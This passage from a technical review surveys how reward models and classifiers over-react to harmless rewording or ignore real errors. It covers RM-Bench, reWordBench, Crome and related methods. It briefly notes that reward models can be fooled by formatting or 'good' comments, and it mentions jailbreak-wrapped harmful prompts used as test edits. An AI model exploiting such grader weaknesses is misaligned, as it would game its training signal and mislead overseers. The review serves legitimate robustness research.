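Another possible remedy is to include invariance-based examples in the training data, with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They made 500 training examples with Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack and asked ten people to label them. They tested on 100 examples that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

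| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity attack at 0.3 | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then edited digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off. Adding the edited digits after adversarial training recovered some accuracy on invariance-based examples but removed much of the robustness to the sensitivity attack. Training on both kinds of examples together gave a better balance, although the ordinary classifier still did best on invariance-based examples.

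The best choice depends on the attacks that a developer expects. If $\psi$ is the share of attacks that are invariance-based, the combined score is

$$\psi \times \text{invariance accuracy} + (1 - \psi) \times \text{sensitivity accuracy}$$

Training on both together has the highest combined score when $\psi$ is between 0.430 and 0.898. Below that range, adversarial training alone does better, and above it, ordinary training does.

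The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used labels from the attack algorithm instead, an ordinary classifier's accuracy on unedited digits fell to 7.9%. The automated attack changes the human label in only some of its images, so labels assigned without checking each image will often be wrong. The results also fluctuated during training. The combined method at one point reached 87% and 76% on the two kinds of attack, but a developer would need a reliable way to know when to stop training.

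### Balanced adversarial training for text

In text, a program can produce plausible examples of both kinds. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested for excessive sensitivity, which they call *fickleness*, by replacing words with synonyms. They tested for excessive invariance, or *obstinacy*, by replacing one word with its opposite. For example, after they changed "employers" to "employee" in one sentence of a pair, the first sentence no longer supported the second, but the language model BERT still classified it as doing so.

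They first tested SAFER, a method that randomly swaps in synonyms during training. On MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful and antonym attacks more successful. A smaller training batch strengthened both effects.

Their remedy trains on both kinds of edit. Let $x$ be the original text, $x_f$ a version with synonyms and $x_o$ a version with an antonym, and let $d$ be the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation. The version called BAT-Triplet adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

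$$\lambda \max\big(0, \; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ weights the term, and the margin $m$ sets how much further away the antonym version should be than the synonym version. Distances run from 0 to 1, and the researchers set $m$ to 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.5, the expression inside the brackets is 0.2 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.7. Training can reduce it by pulling the synonym version closer or pushing the antonym version away. In effect, the method is meant to better align the model's distances with human labels.

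The table also includes A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training that uses only label-preserving edits.

| Model and training | Accuracy on MNLI | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, BAT-Triplet | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
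| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, BAT-Triplet | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Balanced training reduced both failures compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But it protected against synonym attacks much less than SAFER did, so Chen and colleagues describe it as a better compromise that does not eliminate the trade-off.

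The A2T results suggest that the trade-off depends on the training method. A2T made synonym attacks much less successful and left the antonym results almost unchanged. On a second task, detecting duplicate Quora questions, it lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%, while SAFER raised it to 50.1%. The trade-off also depends on the type of edit. When the researchers added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, SAFER produced a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI.

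No human panel checked the labels in these experiments. An antonym does not always change the right answer, so the model may have been right to keep its answer in some of the "successful" antonym attacks. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change.

### Beyond MNIST

MNIST is an unusual test case because its images are nearly black and white and its training radii are very large. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image collection on which classifiers could resist large edits. They expected the same trade-off on photographs once robust training improved. For that to happen, edits within the training radius must change what people see, and training on those edits must make the classifier ignore them.

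There is good evidence that small edits to photographs can change how people label them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) edited photographs from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, by up to 30 in Euclidean distance. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not affect what people see. Online participants viewed each image for 200 milliseconds and chose a category.

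When an adversarially trained classifier guided the edits, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original category. Edits aimed at a category chosen in advance led people to pick it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Edits of the same size guided by an ordinary classifier had little effect. The result changed little for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing alone does not explain it.

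So $\varepsilon^*$ is below 30 for many photographs. But the classifier that guided the most effective edits had a training radius of only 3, so the study does not show that this classifier was trained on wrong labels. Robust classifiers were also still more sensitive than people at these distances, since people needed edits about twice as large as a similar classifier did before their answers changed equally often.

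The evidence is more mixed for the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people spotted edits of this size over 80% of the time, but a person can notice an edit and still give the image its original label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes edits within 8/255 that fooled a robust classifier and led a lecture audience to choose the same wrong class. The audience saw only two images and a short list of classes.

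The larger study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that some edits at this limit obscure the original class, but it has an important gap as a test of invariance. The judges looked only at images that the classifier got wrong according to the benchmark. If an edited image looked like a different class to people but kept its old label from the classifier, it would be among the 7,371 counted as correct, and the researchers assumed that people would agree with the classifier on all of those. They also found preliminary evidence that attacks during training can produce images that no longer fit their labels.

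When training allows larger changes to images, mislabelled training images seem to visibly harm the classifier. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with four existing methods at limits of 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, while the training label is still "frog".

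| Method | Unaltered images, trained at 8/255 | Unaltered images, trained at 16/255 | Attack at 8/255, trained at 8/255 | Attack at 8/255, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.12% | 64.93% | 48.58% | 46.21% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 75.30% | 49.42% | 35.12% |
| AWP | 80.47% | 71.63% | 49.87% | 40.55% |
| FAT | 84.36% | 75.27% | 48.14% | 47.34% |

On MNIST, excessive invariance barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, but here the larger radius reduced it for every method. Larger attacks are also harder to resist, so the drop may not be due to wrong labels.

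Addepalli and colleagues built a method that tries to separate edits that preserve the label a person would give from edits that change it. For some training images, the method penalizes edits that make the image look different from the original, according to a learned measure of visual similarity. The resulting edits probably preserve the human label, so the classifier learns to keep its prediction. For other images, the method applies no such penalty, and the classifier learns to give an answer partway between its predictions for the original and for a strongly edited version.

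Removing both steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.24% to 77.16%, which suggests that conflicting labels cause some of the loss in accuracy. With a larger network, the full method matched AWP on unaltered images and raised accuracy from 30.87% to 35.31% under attacks at 16/255 that mostly preserve the human label. But the method uses the classifier's own prediction in place of a human label, and no panel checked whether the classifier had become less invariant to real changes.

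The researchers also found that low-contrast photographs change their apparent class after smaller edits than high-contrast ones. A single radius for a whole dataset can therefore be too small for one photograph and too large for another.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) avoids part of the problem by defining "adversarial" to exclude any edit that changes the true label, whatever its size. This stops a benchmark from penalising a classifier for responding to a real change, but someone still has to find out which edits change the label. No one seems to have repeated the MNIST study on photographs, with a range of training radii and human labels for the edited images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small edits carries over to large "same-label" ones.

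## Probing a reward model for both failures

To probe a reward model with paired edits, a tester needs three versions of one answer: the original, a rewording that is just as good, and a copy with a single error. The rewording should barely change the score, and the error should lower it.

### The three-version probe

1. Choose a prompt and an answer that competent people judge to be correct.
2. Rewrite the answer without changing what it claims, for example by paraphrasing it or adding headings. Ask people who haven't seen the scores whether the two versions are equally good, and discard the pair if they are not.
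3. Go back to the original and insert one error, leaving every other word alone. Ask people to confirm that this version is worse.
4. Score all three versions under the same prompt, and subtract each new score from the original's.
5. Repeat this for many prompts.

These scores are invented:

| Prompt | Original | Reworded | With one error | Change from rewording | Fall from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
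| A | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The score changes from rewording average zero because the two increases cancel the two decreases. Ignoring sign, the average change is 0.7. The errors lowered the score by 0.25 on average, so rewording changes the score almost three times as much as an error does. With a tolerance of 0.3, this reward model is excessively sensitive on all four prompts and excessively invariant on A, B and D.

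Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, used the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition. The correct answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a vague closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

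So the clause changed the score 19 times as much as the error did. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the reward model's scores, the short correct answer has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one, but only a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long wrong one.

### RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to run comparisons like these on 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one.

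| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | a factual answer by GPT-4o | the same answer with factual errors inserted |
| Mathematics | 529 | a GPT-4o solution with the correct result | another GPT-4o solution with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | a program that passes its tests | a program that fails them |
| Safety | 441 | help with a harmless request, or refusal of a harmful one | the reverse |

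Only the chat domain closely follows the three-version procedure. In mathematics and code, GPT-4o wrote the two answers separately, so they can differ in much more than the error.

Every answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain version, and then summarise that to get a concise one. Three styles of right answer and three of wrong answer give nine comparisons per prompt:

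| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Each cell of the matrix holds the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the right answer higher than the wrong one. Easy accuracy averages the three cells in which the right answer has the richer style, normal accuracy the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy the three in which the wrong answer has the richer style.

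These accuracies record only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Suppose the extra clause had also added 0.19 to the correct answer about Schrödinger's cat, taking it to 4.67. With "short" and "long" as the two styles, the reward model would get the easy comparison right (4.67 vs. 4.47), both normal ones right (4.48 vs. 4.47 and 4.67 vs. 4.66) and the hard one wrong (4.48 vs. 4.66). Its normal accuracy would be perfect even though the error lowered the score by only 0.01. To detect excessive invariance, a tester therefore needs the score differences as well.

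### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 70.1%, while guessing would give 50%. The next year, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a series of much better models from the developer of that top model.

| Model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | Liu and colleagues |
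| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

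The 2024 leader did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, with an accuracy of 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. It scored a wrong solution in a richer style higher than a plainer correct one about seven times in ten. SOLAR was also excessively sensitive to style, but it had the opposite bias, with higher accuracy when the right answer was the plainer one.

Like the 2024 leader, the newest model in the table has 8 billion parameters, but the gap between its easy and hard accuracy is 4.1 points instead of 42.4. It still scores the wrong answer at least as high as the right one in 6.5% of the hard comparisons.

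Several papers from 2026 report lower averages. *Skill-RM* (2026) reaches 91.5% with the language model Qwen3.5-27B, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reaches 88.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% and calls this state of the art among open models, but its comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 61.0% in the *RIGHTDIFF* table and 74.5% in the Skywork paper.

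High scores may also partly reflect overlap between training and test material. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) lists this overlap, known as data contamination, as a concern for RM-Bench and several similar benchmarks. Skywork's developers drew their training pairs from more than 40 public sources, which makes accidental overlap harder to rule out.

### Reading the three accuracies together

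A reward model can improve on the hard comparisons without getting better at finding errors. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training pairs to try to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model rely less on style.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

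Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy, where style gives no help, hardly changed. The reweighting made the model less sensitive to style, but the model was still about as likely to miss an error. This result is not visible from hard accuracy alone, which improved a lot, or from the average, which did not improve.

Scoring each quality separately may not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

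Some evidence suggests that a reward model's RM-Bench score helps predict how well language models trained with it perform. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained with them. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older and widely used test. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

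RM-Bench covers only length and formatting, but newer tests add other kinds of superficial change. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven sets of answer pairs from JudgeBiasBench, covering length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.

### reWordBench

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and leading reward models reached 95% accuracy on it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better.

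| Family | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | add ten quotation marks on each side; put spaces around punctuation; append "and true is true" several times |
| Naturalistic | 10 | paraphrase; translate into Spanish and back; add typing errors; replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets |
| Targeted at one domain | 9 | swap the format of mathematics answers; rename variables in code; put a harmful request inside a prompt meant to defeat safety training |

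Some of these edits, such as putting ten quotation marks around a reply, make an answer slightly worse, so a reward model can reasonably lower its score. Wu and colleagues therefore usually made the same edit to both answers and checked whether the better one still scored higher.

They tested ten leading reward models. These are the results for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, on the items that each edit applies to:

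| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the format of mathematics answers | 95% | 73% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% | 59% |
| Comment "bad" on each line of the right code and "good" on each line of the wrong code | 93% | 22% |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both | 93% | 93% |

The mathematics result comes from an accidental difference in how RewardBench formats correct and wrong answers. Every correct solution has its final result in a box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can do well by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, this model's accuracy fell from just over 95% to 73%, the largest fall of the ten. InternLM2-20B-Reward went from 94% to 95%, so not every model has this weakness.

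The last two rows of the table show why a control is useful. The reward model scored code higher when a comment called the code good. Comments did not confuse the model in general, since the word "bad" did no harm when it appeared on both programs.

A rise in accuracy can also be a sign of excessive sensitivity. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended phrases such as "and true is true". Those phrases carry no information about which answer is better, so they should not have changed the model's rankings.

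### The paraphrase regulariser

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Let $s$ be the human rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\tilde{y}$ be a paraphrase written by a language model, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. Training minimises the average of

$$(r(x, y) - s)^2 + \alpha \, (r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting the rating. The second is the *regulariser*, a penalty that grows with the difference between the two scores. Its strength is set by $\alpha$, which was 10 in the experiments. If people rated an answer 3, and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the second is $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$, so training mostly pulls the two scores together.

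| RewardBench category | Original items, ordinary training | Original items, regularised | Altered items, ordinary training | Altered items, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

In both chat categories, the regulariser cut the fall in accuracy by about half. Although the model trained only on paraphrases, the regulariser also helped against edits that look nothing like them. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, or to choose answers for further training, a language model judge preferred the results from the regularised reward model in up to 59% of cases.

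But accuracy on the original items fell in all four categories, and in the safety category the regularised model was worse on the altered items too. The second term doesn't train the model to respond to errors, and a model that gave every answer the same score would reduce that term to zero. Excessive invariance may therefore explain some of the lost accuracy. reWordBench can't be used to test this, because none of its edits makes one answer worse while leaving the other unchanged.

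### Model judges that miss inserted errors

A *model judge* is a language model prompted to grade answers, often with a written explanation. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five model judges with both kinds of edit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then altered them, and graduate students checked the altered versions. This produced 1,884 answers with an inserted error and 516 with harmless changes. The errors fell into 22 categories, such as wrong units, false facts and ignored instructions.

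The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo did as a judge. The first four columns of figures give the share of errors it missed, and the last gives the share of harmless edits it did not penalise.

| Method | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer and explain | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Score one answer with a grading guide | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
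| Compare two answers with detailed rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Score against a reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The grading guide made the judge much better at ignoring harmless edits but much worse at noticing errors, most likely because the judge changed its scores less often for any reason. The guide's scale ran only from 1 to 3, which left little room to mark down a good answer for one mistake. A scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly. The researchers saw the full trade-off only because they tested both harmless edits and errors. If they had tested only harmless edits, the guide would have looked like a clear improvement.

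When given a reference answer, Llama-3-70B gave a perfect score to at most 5% of the answers with errors. This result is misleadingly good because the model was mostly just grading harshly, and it gave a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless edits.

Sometimes a judge's explanation mentioned the error but its score stayed the same, though counting these cases improved detection only a little. A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that compares two answers on several criteria before choosing one. Rewarding it only for the final choice raised its accuracy on that choice from 72.75% to 74.93%, but lowered its accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%. A correct ranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge found the error.

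The judges in the 2024 study are several generations old, so their miss rates are weak evidence about the best current models. The study's design is still useful because it measures both failures on the same answers.

### What can spoil a probe

The most common danger is a rewrite that changes the quality of the answer. RM-Bench's concise chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the detailed right answers average 351. A summary that short has to drop information a reader might want and may even drop the sentence with the error, so a reward model may be right to score the longer answer higher. Answers in the same style can also differ in length. The detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the right ones, so a preference for length lowers normal accuracy as well.

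One precaution is to apply the same rewrite to both the correct answer and the one with the error, as Wu and colleagues usually did. If the rewrite improves or harms both equally, the comparison remains fair. Another precaution is to have people check every edit. Doddapaneni and colleagues did this and found that some of the edits GPT-4 Turbo had made to introduce errors were harmless, so they moved these to the set of harmless edits. Without that check, they would have counted a judge's correct decisions as misses.

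Human raters also disagree, often by a lot. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined HelpSteer2, in which several people rated the same answers from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by at least two points on helpfulness for 43% of the answers, and on correctness for 42%. In MultiPref, where people compared two answers, raters had opposite preferences on 46% of the pairs. Raters agreed much more on harmlessness, where they were unanimous on 87% of the examples.

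If half the panel thinks a rewording improves the answer, it is unclear whether the reward model should change its score. A tester can avoid most such cases by inserting errors that people can check, such as a wrong date, and by keeping only rewordings that the panel rates as good as the original. The results then apply only to clear cases, not to matters of taste.

RM-Bench and the original RewardBench assume that one answer in every pair is better. A reward model can get 100% on both benchmarks and still give very different scores to two equally good answers. Specificity measures this failure. RewardBench 2 has a section on ties.

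Which answer is better can also depend on the request. A bulleted list is a matter of style in most replies, but not if the user asked for a single paragraph. The *RIGHTDIFF* training data therefore labels differences in length and formatting as immaterial unless the user specifically asked for them. A tester who applies one rewriting rule to every prompt needs the same exception. Otherwise, some "harmless" edits will break an instruction, and the reward model will be right to lower the score.

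## Training a reward model on both kinds of pair

The paraphrase regulariser trains a reward model to ignore rewording, but not to notice errors. Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) adds training pairs for both purposes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, McGill University and Mila introduced it in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

### The causal assumptions

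Crome divides the attributes of an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ into two groups. *Causal attributes* $C(A)$, such as accuracy, determine how good the answer is. *Spurious attributes*, such as length, only tend to accompany good answers. The true reward $R^*$ depends on the question and the causal attributes alone:

$$R^*(Q, A) = f^*(Q, C(A))$$

Under this assumption, an edit that affects only spurious attributes always preserves the label. The researchers also assume that the function $f^*$ would stay the same if the labellers or the source of answers changed, while the link between length and quality might change. There may be very many spurious attributes, and nobody has a full list, so Crome requires only the causal ones.

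### How Crome makes its pairs

The process starts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs.

1. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question and its two answers and names five attributes that matter for that question.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute, and the rejected answer to be better on one attribute, leaving the rest alone. Five attributes give up to ten new pairs, in which the better version is the winner.
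3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, go under an unrelated question with the label "tie".
5. A reward model trained on the original pairs predicts the new labels. Crome keeps a pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 0.5 for a tie.

The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

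In one example from the paper, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The bicycle question below is invented, but the other details come from the paper.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes of global warming, in a table | greenhouse gases trap heat | greenhouse gases make the sky brighter | first wins |
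| Two causes of global warming, in a table | a table | the same text without the table | first wins |
| How do I mend a bicycle tyre? | greenhouse gases trap heat | greenhouse gases make the sky brighter | tie |

Format counts as causal here because the user asked for a table.

The ties correct a side effect of the quality pairs. A clearer explanation is often longer, so a pair meant to teach clarity can also teach the model to prefer longer answers. Under the bicycle question, neither the clarity nor the length raises the reward. This kind of tie also needs no new rewriting, which could accidentally change an answer's quality.

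But a reward model could satisfy these ties by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, and still favour length among relevant answers. In fact, Srivastava and colleagues describe the ties as training the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. Only experiments can show whether the ties also help when both answers are relevant.

### The training loss

Let $\Delta$ be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer wins. With the winner always listed first, training minimises

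$$\sum_{\text{wins}} -\log \sigma(\Delta) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would push tied answers apart and must be a slip.)

| Score gap $\Delta$ | Loss if the first answer should win | Loss if the pair is a tie |
|---|---|---|
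| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

A model that gives every answer the same score has the lowest possible loss on the ties, but it can't reduce its loss on the wins.

The researchers also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in what the reward model learns grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. However, the proof assumes that editing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, and the ties exist because such edits do change spurious attributes.

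### Results for Crome

The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs using answers to other questions. These results are for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that read two answers together and choose one. In the last row, the open model Gemma-3-27B, rather than Gemini, named the attributes and rewrote the answers.

| Training | RewardBench average | Chat with subtle differences | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
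|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 72.71% |
| Crome with Gemma-3-27B | 85.15% | 68.75% | 83.51% | 91.13% | 67.90% |

The paper's headline gains are up to 5.4 points on average, 13.18 on safety and 7.19 on reasoning. The first three rows of the table show averages over three training runs, and by those averages the gains over RRM are 5.30, 12.44 and 7.12. Crome did best on 21 of 23 reWordBench edits with Gemini and improved on 18 of 23 with Gemma-3-27B, although it was not trained on any of them. The researchers had to rebuild reWordBench from its description because its developers had not released it.

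On new pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome scored 74.02% and RRM 75.20%. We would expect a small loss there from a model that has stopped using cues specific to its training data. The results for subtle differences in chat are less encouraging, because Crome did worse than RRM in several settings, by as much as 3.3 points.

Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-N selection on the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 4 candidates per prompt, the response Crome chose beat the ordinary reward model's choice in 28.08% of comparisons and lost in 13.85%. With 32 candidates, it won 44.79% and lost 21.88%. Crome's lead in percentage points grew because there were fewer ties, while its share of the comparisons with a winner stayed at about two thirds.

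In best-of-N tests on harmful requests, fewer attacks succeeded when Crome chose the answer than when the ordinary reward model did, but choosing from more candidates made the chosen answers less safe with both models. With 2 candidates, 32.18% of attacks succeeded with Crome and 32.76% with the ordinary model. With 32 candidates, these figures rose to 39.39% and 42.11%.

### What the ties add

Every version of Crome with ties did better on average than a version trained on quality pairs without ties. Ties under unrelated questions gave the highest RewardBench average, while *causally aligned* ties gave the best results on reWordBench. To make a causally aligned tie, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one on the causal attributes while keeping its original style. The rewritten answer and the preferred one then form a tie under their own question.

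That result makes sense, since reWordBench tests harmless changes to relevant answers, and aligned ties show the reward model such changes directly, unlike ties under unrelated questions. But these rewrites are harder to get right, as the researchers found that the content often didn't match perfectly. A tie between unequal answers teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference.

### DynaCF

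*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reweights existing training pairs instead of adding new ones. It uses simple rules to make versions of the preferred answer with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing, and gives the pair less weight if the reward model's preference depends on those features.

Let $m$ be the original margin, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, and let $m_k$ be the margin with the $k$-th of $K$ altered versions. The sensitivity $s$ and the weight $w$ are

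$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad w = \max(0.1, \; 1 - s)$$

The second part of $s$ adds a penalty, with strength $\mu$, when an alteration makes the rejected answer win. If a margin of 1.2 falls to 0.9 in one altered version and 0.7 in another, the average change is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the margin falls to 0.1 in both, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

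The minimum keeps any pair from dropping out completely. That seems wise, because *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that filtering out format-biased pairs substantially reduced RewardBench accuracy.

| Model and training | RM-Bench easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
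| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The reweighting that Wang and colleagues tried in *Patterning in Practice* raised hard accuracy but lowered easy accuracy. DynaCF raised both hard and normal accuracy without a meaningful loss on easy comparisons, which suggests that the model also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the length differences that remain within each style could explain some of the gain. DynaCF's scores are still far below the 96.0% of the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

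The weights have to change as the reward model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the 4B model's average fell to 66.4%, lower than with no reweighting. An untrained reward model hasn't learned the shortcuts yet, so its reactions don't show which pairs will teach it those shortcuts.

### CausalRM

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which changes the reward model's internal structure. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers $h$. CausalRM maps $h$ to a *causal* part $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a *non-causal* part $z^{nc}$ of 512, and calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone.

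An extra component, the adversary, tries to predict people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, while training adjusts the rest of the network to make it fail. Jacobsen and colleagues used the same device to remove label information from the numbers that an image classifier discards. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}$$

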